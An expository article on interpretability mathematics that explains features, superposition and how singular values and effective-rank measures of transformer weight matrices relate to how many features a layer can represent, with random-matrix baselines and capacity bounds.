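# What the Singular Values of Trained Weights Reveal About How Many Features a Layer Represents

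## What are features, superposition and the spectrum of a weight matrix?

A neural network transforms its input by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of learned numbers, its weight matrix, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The weights stay fixed after training. The list a layer holds is called its activation, which changes with the input, and the length of that list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions.

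Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what trained networks compute. It usually does this by identifying features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this word names a city". Language models seem to represent many more features than their layers have dimensions, and nobody has a complete list of the features of any large model. But anyone who can download a model can inspect its weight matrices and compute their singular values, a short list of numbers that summarizes each matrix. Researchers have tried to use these values to learn how many features a layer represents, how much the features interfere with one another, and where in the network they are.

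### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output through another. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

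Attention layers move information between token positions. Each contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices turn stream vectors into shorter vectors, whose inner products determine how much each earlier position contributes to the current one. The value matrix extracts the information to move, and the output matrix maps it back to the width of the stream. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. An up-projection matrix widens the vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry of the wider vector (these entries are the neurons), and a down-projection matrix returns the result to the stream.

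*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of models, gives a sense of scale. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, each MLP has 14,336 neurons, and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. Each up-projection is therefore a 14,336 by 4,096 matrix. Each layer has 32 attention heads, and each head works in 128 dimensions.

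The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it. Elhage and colleagues consider a 50-layer transformer whose MLPs are four times as wide as the stream. At the halfway point, the layers on each side contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### Features as directions

Most work on features starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as the sum z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and fᵢ is its direction. The strengths may depend on the text in complicated, nonlinear ways, but the activation must be a linear function of the strengths. Earlier evidence for the hypothesis came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king"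 minus "man" plus "woman" is near the vector for "queen".

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of the kind above. Linear accessibility, which does not follow from linear representation, means that a linear probe can recover each feature. That is, each feature has a fixed vector whose inner product with the activation is roughly the feature's strength.

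*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects cases for and against the hypothesis. In one case for it, Neel Nanda and colleagues probed the activations of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Whether the board was linearly readable therefore depended on which property the researchers called the feature. The cases against the hypothesis include several models that place the days of the week around a circle and others that place numbers along a spiral.

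These counterexamples refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are single directions. The weak version, that some are, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data for each claim. The circle also makes features hard to count, since it could be one two-dimensional feature or seven overlapping directions. The discussion below mostly treats features as single directions, because nearly all the mathematics does.

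### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. This causes interference, which is the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features whose directions are not perpendicular to its own. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose two neighbouring features are active, each at strength 1. The inner product of the activation with the first direction is 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference. If features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input, interference is rare.

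A smaller example from Elhage and colleagues shows why the method of reading features matters as much as their overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works it out exactly. Two features, z₁ and z₂, are each independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. The layer has one dimension, and the features point in opposite directions, so the activation is h = z₁ − z₂. It equals 1 when only the first feature is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when neither or both are on.

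A decoder now has to recover both features from h. One option uses the ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). These estimates are exact unless both features are on at once, which happens with probability p². The mean squared error for each feature is then p², the feature's variance is p(1 − p), and the share of variance explained is

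R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this comes to 0.89, and at p = 0.01 to 0.99. As the features become rarer it approaches 1.

The best linear decoder does much worse. Its estimate of the first feature is p + h/2. At p = 0.01, this gives 0.51 when only the first feature is on, where the right answer is 1, and −0.49 when only the second is on, where the right answer is 0. A straight line that rises as h goes from 0 to 1 must also fall as h goes from 0 to −1, so the second feature lowers the estimate of the first. Both features contribute equally to the variance of h, so the squared correlation between z₁ and h is exactly one half for any p, however small. A feature can therefore be represented linearly even when a linear decoder cannot recover it accurately, and a failed linear probe does not show that the feature is absent.

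The alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature and always report the other as off. This gives a total squared error of p, compared with 2p² when the features share the dimension and the decoder uses a ReLU. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 it reduces the error by a factor of 50. This is consistent with the results of Elhage and colleagues, whose small trained networks used superposition when the features were sparse and the output had a ReLU, but never when the network was purely linear.

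Single neurons often respond to several unrelated features. This is easily confused with superposition, but Shi and colleagues point out that it can happen even when the feature directions don't overlap. If two perpendicular feature directions lie at 45° to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, but rotating the directions to align with the axes recovers both features completely.

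### What a singular value measures

A weight matrix turns input vectors into output vectors, generally changing both their direction and their length. The singular value decomposition breaks this action into separate stretches. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (3, 9) and (3, −1), which are also perpendicular. Most perpendicular pairs do not stay perpendicular under this matrix. It sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (3, 4) and (0, 5), which are far from perpendicular.

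Every matrix has such a special set of perpendicular input directions with perpendicular outputs. The factor by which the matrix lengthens or shortens each of them is a singular value. In the example (1, 1) has length √2 and its output has length √90, a factor of 6.71. The factor for (1, −1) is 2.24. In symbols, with v for an input direction of length 1, u for the matching output direction and σ for the singular value,

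W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

We can apply the matrix to any vector by measuring how much of the vector lies along each v, multiplying that amount by the matching σ, and placing the result along the matching u. *Singular Value Decomposition*, a lecture note from TU Berlin, describes this as transporting each input direction to an output direction and scaling it.

The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its singular values from largest to smallest. The number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions it can output. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0) has singular values 5 and 0, so its rank is 1, and every output lies on the line through the origin and (3, 4). A matrix's rank can't exceed its number of rows or columns, so the Llama up-projection, with 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, has at most 4,096 nonzero singular values. The value and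 output matrices of a single head, multiplied together, make a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of rank at most 128. Trained matrices seldom have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers often replace rank with softer counts such as effective rank.

Singular values have one clear advantage over the individual entries of a matrix, because rotating the residual stream changes the entries but not the singular values. The stream's axes are arbitrary because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole stream along with every matrix connected to it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

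Other changes to the weights alter the singular values without changing what the model computes. In an attention head, one can multiply the value matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the change by multiplying the output matrix by the inverse. Unless the invertible matrix is a rotation, the spectra of both weight matrices will generally change. A spectrum therefore describes a particular set of weights, and another set that computes the same function can have a different spectrum. The same issue arises for features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) presents the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

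### Weights, feature directions and activations

Much of the confusion about spectra and features comes from running together separate matrices, each with its own singular values.

| Matrix | What it contains | What researchers know of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight matrix | The learned numbers by which a layer multiplies its input | All of it, for any model whose weights they hold |
| Feature matrix | One column for each feature direction | Given in toy models, unknown in trained language models |
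| Matrix of activations | One column for each token or input | Whatever they record by running the model, which changes with the inputs |

Under the linear representation hypothesis, the matrix of activations equals the feature matrix times a matrix of feature strengths. The next layer's weight matrix then multiplies the activations.

The feature matrix, the activation matrix and the weight matrix need not have similar spectra. For example, a layer of width two might have two features along perpendicular axes, so that its feature matrix has singular values 1 and 1. If the model runs on 100 tokens, with the first feature on for 64 of them, the second on for 4 others, and neither on for the rest, the activation matrix has singular values 8 and 2. These differ only because the first feature is on more often. The next layer's weight matrix could be the one from the previous section, with singular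 values 6.71 and 2.24. Different text would change the singular values of the activation matrix but not those of the other two.

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the input is a list of feature strengths, so the columns of the first weight matrix are the feature directions, and its spectrum is the spectrum of those directions. A layer in the middle of a language model receives activations in which the features are already mixed together, so the columns of its weight matrix need not be feature directions. The embedding matrix comes closest to the toy case because it holds one vector for each token, but token identity is only the simplest of the features a model represents.

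Researchers most often estimate the unknown feature matrix with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on recorded activations from one layer. Its first half multiplies an activation by a matrix and typically applies a ReLU, producing a list of coefficients much longer than the layer is wide. Its second half multiplies each coefficient by a direction from a learned dictionary and adds up the results. Training reduces the gap between this sum and the original activation and penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The learned dictionary directions are the estimates of the feature directions. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known example in which researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening that direction steered the model's text towards the bridge.

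Such dictionaries may not contain the features that a network actually uses. Levine notes that the classical guarantees for recovering a dictionary require the combinations of active features to be well spread, but in real networks features tend to occur together. More worryingly, Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

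The method also needs many recorded activations, and its results depend on the text that produced them. We can calculate the spectrum of a weight matrix from the weights alone, without using any text or running the model. But reading the spectrum as a count of features is risky even in the best case, where the feature matrix is known. In the two-feature example, that matrix is a single row, (1, −1), which has one singular value but represents two features. What can we learn about a model's features from the spectrum of its weights?

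## How is effective rank computed, and what does an untrained matrix score?

The rank of a weight matrix carries almost no information, because a matrix of independent random entries from a continuous distribution already has the highest rank its shape allows. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) proves this in a lemma. Four measures of effective rank are common, and they often give different values for the same matrix.

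### Four measures of one spectrum

Consider a matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Its rank is 5.

Effective rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted to tune a set of parameters until a matrix lost rank. Ordinary rank was useless for this because it changes only in whole steps, so an optimiser cannot follow it downhill. Their replacement divides each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The entropy of the shares measures how even they are, and effective rank is the exponential of that entropy:

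effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …), where pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

In the example the singular values add up to 14, so the largest has a share of 10/14 and the other four have 1/14 each. The entropy is 0.994 and the effective rank is 2.70. A matrix with k equal singular values and no others scores k, and any other matrix scores between 1 and its rank. Multiplying the matrix by a constant does not change the score.

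Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Here that is 104/100, or 1.04. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the squared singular values, divided by the sum of their fourth powers. Here that is 104²/10,004, or 1.08.

The energy threshold is the number of singular values, starting from the largest, needed to reach a chosen share of the sum of all the squared values. The value 10 contributes 100 of the total 104, about 96%, so the 90% threshold gives 1. The 99% threshold gives 4, because the three largest values contribute only 98.1%.

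The measures differ in whether they use the singular values or their squares, and in how much weight they give to the largest ones. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, derives formulas of this kind from a single family, the Rényi entropies, which have an adjustable order q. For shares pᵢ, the corresponding count of dimensions is (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q)). As q approaches 1 this becomes the exponential of the ordinary entropy. At q = 2 it is 1 divided by the sum of squared shares, and as q goes to infinity it is 1 divided by the largest share. The example spectrum then gives six possible answers:

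| Shares taken of | q → 1 | q = 2 | q → ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular values | 2.70 (effective rank) | 1.88 | 1.40 |
| Squared singular values | 1.24 | 1.08 (participation ratio) | 1.04 (stable rank) |

Most of the gap between 2.70 and 1.04 comes from the squaring, which raises the largest value's share of the total from 71% to 96%. The order q matters more when the spectrum is less lopsided. Del Giudice analysed 30 personality traits in 617,180 people, using the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which correspond to squared singular values. The counts were 17.5, 10.8 and 4.4 for q = 1, 2 and infinity.

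The energy threshold is outside this family, and it undercounts equal singular values. 苏剑林 (Jianlin Su, 2025), in *Matrix Effective Rank*, points out that a matrix with n equal singular values should score n because no direction is weaker than any other. With 4,096 equal values, the 99% threshold gives 4,056. Del Giudice also says that cut-offs such as 80% or 90% are often arbitrary.

Su adds that researchers have no agreed definition of "effective rank". Some take the entropy of the squared singular values, as Su and colleagues did for the language model Moonlight, so one paper could report 2.70 and another 1.24 for the same matrix. Squares look like the more natural choice for a weight matrix, even by Roy and Vetterli's own argument for their unsquared version. They show that effective rank is the average number of significant dimensions per vector for random vectors whose variances along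 perpendicular directions equal the singular values. But if a layer's inputs vary equally in all directions, the variances of its outputs are the squared singular values. The rest of the discussion keeps Roy and Vetterli's original definition because it is the usual one.

### The scores of a random matrix

Training usually starts from independent random weights, and the spectrum of a large random matrix is almost completely predictable. Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n, and independent entries with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, give in its form for singular values, places them between σ₋ = s(√n − √m) and σ₊ = s(√n + √m). Between these edges their density is

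P(σ) = √((σ₊² − σ²)(σ² − σ₋²)) / (π s² m σ).

The law holds for large matrices, and the entries need not be Gaussian.

For a square matrix the lower edge is 0. Dividing every singular value by s√n gives a rescaled value x between 0 and 2, with the much simpler density √(4 − x²)/π. The average of x² under this density is 1 and the average of x⁴ is 2. The n squared values therefore add up to about n, the fourth powers add up to about 2n, and the largest squared value is about 4. This gives

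participation ratio ≈ n²/(2n) = n/2

stable rank ≈ n/4

The logarithm of effective rank equals ln(Σx) − (Σ x ln x)/(Σx). The average of x is 8/(3π), or 0.849, so the first term is ln(0.849n). The second term is (ln 64 − 4)/3, or 0.053. Effective rank is therefore about 0.849 × e^(−0.053) × n, or 0.805n. This derivation comes from the supplement to *Optimized Analog Information Multiplexing Across Custom-Tailored MetaCavity Configurations* (2019), a physics paper about sending signals through a metal cavity. In its simulations, the formula also held for very small matrices.

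The same density gives the energy thresholds. Under the general law, which also covers matrices that aren't square, an untrained m × n matrix has a participation ratio of about mn/(m + n) and a stable rank of about mn/(√m + √n)². The table shows what two untrained matrices would score, one of them with the shape of the up-projection in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Measure | 4,096 × 4,096 | 14,336 × 4,096 |
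| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Effective rank | 3,297 | 3,936 |
| 99% energy threshold | 3,156 | 3,937 |
| 90% energy threshold | 2,088 | 3,058 |
| Participation ratio | 2,048 | 3,186 |
| Stable rank | 1,024 | 1,740 |

A square matrix of width 4,096 filled with random numbers has a stable rank of about 1,024, so finding that value in a trained matrix doesn't show that the model has learned to use a quarter of its dimensions. Comparisons between layers can mislead too, because an untrained up-projection has a much higher participation ratio than an untrained square attention matrix simply because of its shape. A value below full rank is evidence of learning only if it also differs from the value for a random matrix of the same shape. This baseline depends on the type of initialisation, but not on the standard deviation of the initial weights, since none of these measures depends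 on overall scale. Some networks start from matrices whose singular values are all equal, and for those the baseline effective rank is full rank.

In the cavity experiment, the measured 8-by-8 matrices had an average effective rank of 5.7, compared with a baseline of 6.5 for random matrices of the same size. The measured average was lower because part of the signal stayed constant across measurements and produced one large singular value. Subtracting that part raised the average to 6.4.

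A matrix can match the baseline and still have learned something. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) describes a threshold for detecting a signal in random data. Suppose the rows of a random matrix have variance s² in every direction except one, where the variance is larger. That direction produces a singular value outside the random range only if its variance exceeds s²(1 + √c), where c is the number of columns divided by the number of rows. For a square matrix, the threshold is 2s². A weaker signal leaves the largest singular value at the edge of the random range. Trained language models do contain singular values well outside that range, but their absence from a given matrix would be weak evidence that it has learned nothing.

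### Different spectra for the same function

Sets of weights that compute the same function can have different spectra, which can change these measures a lot. For example, an MLP with five inputs, five neurons and five outputs might have the identity for both weight matrices. Each matrix then has five singular values of 1 and an effective rank of 5. Because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive a, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a and dividing its output weights by a leaves the network's function unchanged, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out.

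Setting a = 10 for one neuron gives the input matrix singular values of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, as in the earlier example. Its effective rank falls from 5 to 2.70, and the output matrix's falls to 4.34. Increasing a further brings the input matrix's effective rank arbitrarily close to 1 without changing what the network computes.

This freedom does not extend to every MLP, because the smooth nonlinear functions in many language models, such as GELU, don't satisfy the scaling rule. But Llama's MLPs still have it for one of the two matrices that take the residual stream as input. The layer applies a nonlinear function to the first matrix's output, then multiplies the result entry by entry with the second matrix's output. One can therefore scale a row of the second matrix by any nonzero number and undo the change in the down-projection.

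Attention heads allow much more, because one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the value and output matrices without changing the head's output. In a 128-dimensional head, one can choose the invertible matrix so that all 128 singular values of the value matrix become 1. The value matrix then has an effective rank of exactly 128 whatever the head has learned, and the output matrix takes on the nonzero singular values of the product of the two matrices. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only this product can be identified from the head's output.

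Query and key matrices have a similar freedom, but some architectures restrict it:

- In rotary position encoding, the model rotates query and key vectors in a set of planes, by angles that depend on token position. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that one can then only rotate and rescale within each plane. The rescaling still changes both spectra.
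- In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, so they must also share the inserted matrices. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, under conditions such as full rank, no other change to the weights preserves the function of this kind of attention.

The problem does not affect the product of the query and key matrices or the product of the value and output matrices. Conventions differ on the order of multiplication and on which matrix to transpose. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) argues that measuring only one factor describes one way of writing the head down rather than the head itself. With rotary encoding, the query–key product also varies with the distance between the two tokens, so a head has one such product for each distance.

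The products need their own baselines. For a 128-dimensional head in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a random value matrix has a participation ratio of about 124, and the product of random value and output matrices has a ratio of about 120. The difference is larger for square n × n matrices, where the ratio is n/2 for one random matrix and n/3 for a product of two.

Many models multiply each dimension of the stream by a learned factor just before a weight matrix. Researchers can absorb these factors into the matrix or leave them out, and this choice affects the spectrum, even for the products.

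No product solves the problem as neatly for a ReLU MLP. The down-projection times the up-projection doesn't change when neurons are rescaled, but it leaves out the ReLU between them, so it isn't what the layer computes. A simple fix is to rescale each neuron so that its input and output weights have equal length before computing the spectra. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) uses a different invariant quantity, the rank of the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. Computing that rank requires a set of inputs, so it loses the main advantage of weight spectra, which can be computed from the weights alone.

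Still, training is more likely to produce some equivalent sets of weights than others. Most training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step and so favours sets with a small sum of squares. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) restates a known result that minimising the sum of squares over all ways of splitting a given matrix into a product of two amounts to penalising the sum of the product's singular values. In the split with the smallest sum of squares, each factor's singular values are the square roots of the product's. The spectra of separate matrices can therefore be informative about a model trained in a particular way, even though the model's function alone doesn't determine them.

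The effective ranks of a product and its factors still differ, however. A product with singular values 100, 1, 1, 1, 1 splits into two factors, each with singular values 10, 1, 1, 1, 1. The product's effective rank is 1.24, and each factor's is 2.70.

### Reasons for choosing a measure

Andriianov and colleagues chose effective rank because it predicted how far they could compress a matrix. They trained small Llama-style models with a modified weight decay that subtracts roughly the same amount from every singular value, so the small ones shrink by a larger proportion. In a model with 257 million parameters, one setting cut the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.10%. They then replaced each weight matrix with a lower-rank approximation. Keeping as many dimensions as the effective rank preserved the model's quality, while keeping fewer made the model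 much worse. Stable rank did not predict this threshold, since it can stay near 1 when one singular value is much larger than many others that the model needs.

A large square random matrix shows the same contrast. Truncating it to its effective rank keeps about 99.4% of the sum of its squared singular values, while truncating it to its stable rank keeps only about 62%. Effective rank therefore does better partly because it is a larger number.

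The rule also had exceptions in Andriianov and colleagues' models. Compressing the token embeddings and the output head to their effective ranks sharply reduced quality, so the researchers left both uncompressed. The models with the clearest threshold had also been trained towards concentrated spectra, so effective rank might not predict compressibility as well in ordinary models.

Stable rank takes much less computation because, as Su notes, the sum of squared singular values equals the sum of squared entries, so one needs only the largest singular value instead of the full decomposition. Del Giudice recommends the entropy version for general use and the q = 2 version as a cautious lower estimate, and considers the version that depends on the largest value too insensitive for most purposes. That advice concerns correlations between measured variables, where a direction with little variance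 may well be noise. In a weight matrix, however, a small singular value may matter a great deal if the activations are large along its input direction.

*Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (2025) estimates a single effective rank for a whole network. The entropy measure is computed separately for each matrix and may give different values for different matrices, so the paper instead constrains most of the network's matrices to the same rank.

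A paper that uses Roy and Vetterli's formula throughout can still report numbers on different scales. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026) apply it to weight matrices, gradients and the covariance of a layer's activations. The singular values of a covariance matrix are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred activations. If a weight matrix and a centred activation matrix both had singular values 10, 1, 1, 1, 1, their method would give 2.70 for the weights and 1.24 for the activations.

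## How many features can a layer of a given width hold?

The measures in the previous section all count dimensions, but a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. How many more depends on what "hold" means. We might require only that each feature have its own direction, or that a linear probe can read it, a slower algorithm can recover it, or the next layer can compute with it. For a layer of ordinary size, these definitions give capacities from a few thousand features to more than 10¹⁷.

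In this section, m is the width of the layer, d is the number of features, and k is the largest number of features active on any one input. Logarithms are natural unless they count bits. The running example is a layer of width 4,096, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a million features, 50 of them active at a time. Nobody knows the true values of d and k for a language model, and a million features may be too low. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites work at Anthropic that found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the Anthropic researchers thought the full number was probably still orders of magnitude higher.

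### Independent and nearly perpendicular directions

A set of directions is independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. The number of independent feature directions is the rank of the feature matrix, which can't exceed m. If all the feature directions are independent, one linear map recovers every feature exactly, however many are active. The example layer can hold at most 4,096 features with independent directions.

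With more than m features, different combinations of strengths must produce the same activation. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Suppose red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120° apart. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) then lands on the same point as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), because equal amounts of all three colours cancel. But if at most two colours are active and no strength is negative, every point in the plane corresponds to only one combination of strengths. The layer can then no longer represent salmon or white, which need all three colours. Every count above m depends on a restriction of this kind on the inputs.

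Suppose we let directions overlap slightly, so that the inner product of any two unit directions is at most μ in size. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a classical result about squeezing points into fewer dimensions, implies that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the width. Garg and colleagues give a short proof. Build each direction from m entries, each +1/√m or −1/√m according to a coin flip. Every direction then has length 1, and the inner product of two directions is the average of m random signs. The chance that this average exceeds μ in size is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than d²/2 pairs, so if d²exp(−mμ²/2) is below 1, at least one outcome of the coin flips keeps every pair within μ. This holds whenever

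d < exp(mμ²/4).

At width 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions. At 0.2 it guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷, and at 0.05 only 12, which is useless because 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular. The guaranteed number grows exponentially with width at any fixed tolerance, but it depends heavily on the tolerance. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that the construction is close to the best possible, because keeping d directions within μ of perpendicular requires a width of at least order log d/(μ² log(1/μ)).

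A million nearly perpendicular directions fit into 4,096 dimensions at a tolerance of about 0.116. But 50 active features could each add 0.116 to the reading of another feature, for a total of 5.8, when the reading for a feature that is fully on should be 1. So we can't treat the number of nearly perpendicular directions as the number of features that can be read.

### Recovery by sparse optimisation

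Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Here the list holds the feature strengths and the measurements are the m entries of the activation. The standard decoder, basis pursuit, considers all lists of strengths that would produce the observed activation and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With a suitable feature matrix, it recovers every list with at most k nonzero entries exactly, at a width of order

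k log(d/k).

In the example, 50 × ln(20,000) is about 500.

Two lists with k active features each can produce the same activation only if the feature matrix sends their difference to zero. That difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the matrix can keep all such lists distinct by roughly preserving the length of every list with at most 2k nonzero entries. A strong enough version of this condition also ensures that basis pursuit finds the right list. For any particular set of 2k features, the chance that a random matrix fails to preserve lengths shrinks exponentially with the width m. The number of such sets grows roughly like (d/2k)²ᵏ, so a width of order k log(d/k) is enough to make failure on any of them unlikely.

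The constants are small. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a width of about 2k ln(d/k) for recovering typical nonnegative lists without noise, which is about 990 in the example. For the Lasso, a related method that tolerates some mismatch with the activation, it quotes about 2k ln(d − k), or 1,380. By this standard, a layer of width 4,096 is more than wide enough.

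But the decoder has to know the feature matrix, and the matrix has to satisfy the length condition. Shi and colleagues point out that wide angles between the directions are not enough. The three colour directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, yet no decoder can distinguish all three colours at full strength from none. Basis pursuit also solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, which takes much more computation than one layer of a network performs.

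### One linear map for every sparse input

A neuron in the next layer starts by taking the inner product of the activation with a fixed vector of weights, called a read vector. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how wide a layer must be for all d of its features to be linearly accessible, meaning that each feature has a read vector whose inner product with the activation is within ε of the feature's strength. This must hold for every input with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that a width of order k² log d is sufficient and one of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary.

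The coin-flip construction shows what width is sufficient. If each feature's read vector is its own direction, k active features cause an interference of at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps this within ε, and the earlier formula then gives a width of 4k² ln(d)/ε². In the example, k² ln d alone is about 35,000, more than eight times the actual width. With the factor 4/ε² included and an error of one half, the proof requires a width of about 550,000, at which the layer holds fewer than two features per dimension. By the same calculation, a layer of width 4,096 with a million features is guaranteed to keep the error within one half only when at most four features are active.

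The lower bound is harder to prove because the read vectors can differ from the feature directions. Linear reading doesn't require the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular. A simplified version of a construction by Garg and colleagues starts with nearly perpendicular directions and adds two dimensions to the layer. Every feature direction gets the same large number in the first new dimension and zero in the second, while every read vector gets zero in the first and a large number in the second. This makes the feature directions almost parallel but doesn't change their inner products with the read vectors, so the readings are as accurate as before.

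The proof therefore works with a d × d table of the inner products between read vectors and feature directions. It goes as follows:

1. The rank of the table is at most m, because all the vectors in it have m entries. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, or the readings would be wrong even with one feature active.
2. By Alon's theorem, a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere has a high rank. If m is too small, some entry off the diagonal must therefore exceed ε/k in size.
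3. The same argument applies to any group of d/(4k + 1) features, so every such group contains an interfering pair.
4. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, converts this into a minimum number of interfering pairs. There are enough of them that at least one read vector must pick up more than ε/k from each of 2k other features.
5. At least k of those 2k contributions have the same sign. On an input with just those k features active at full strength, the reading is off by more than ε.

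Ignoring its constant, the lower bound in the example is about 6,300. The proof does not specify the constant, so the bound does not strictly rule out a width of 4,096.

Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either on or off, where reading a feature only requires comparing the inner product with a threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the read vector therefore does not help much, because an increasing function can't separate values that a threshold fails to separate. In the earlier example of two features in opposite directions, a ReLU decoder was far better than a linear one because it improved the numerical estimates. For deciding whether the first feature is on, a threshold of one half on the activation already does as well as the ReLU, and both fail only when the two features are on together.

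### Typical inputs

The k² in these bounds comes from the worst possible combination of active features. In a layer with random feature directions, overlaps are typically about 1/√m. If k of them all shift a reading in the same direction, the interference is about k/√m, and keeping it small requires m to be of order k². If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the interference is about √(k/m), so m only needs to be of order k. Several papers from 2026 have worked out what this second case allows.

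Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features first and then draws the feature directions at random. All d readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ).

For an error of one half and a 1% chance of failure, the example needs a width of about 7,600. This guarantee applies to each set of active features separately, so one fixed choice of directions can still fail on some sets.

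Li and colleagues find the exact point at which threshold reading starts to work for random directions and on/off features. As k and d/k grow, the chance that all d answers are right goes to 1 above the width

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(d − k)))²

and to 0 below it. The formula has a simple explanation. The interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/m). Among the d − k inactive features, the largest upward error is about √(2 ln(d − k)) standard deviations, and among the k active ones, the largest downward error is about √(2 ln k). Inactive features should read 0 and active ones 1, so a threshold can separate them only if these two errors add up to less than 1. The best threshold is above one half, because there are many more inactive features to go wrong.

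This gives about 3,200 for the example. The limit applies for large k, and k is only 50 here, but a direct Gaussian estimate at width 4,096 also gives a roughly 95% chance that all million answers are right. So a layer of this size could hold a million features in the linear sense on a typical input, though not on every input.

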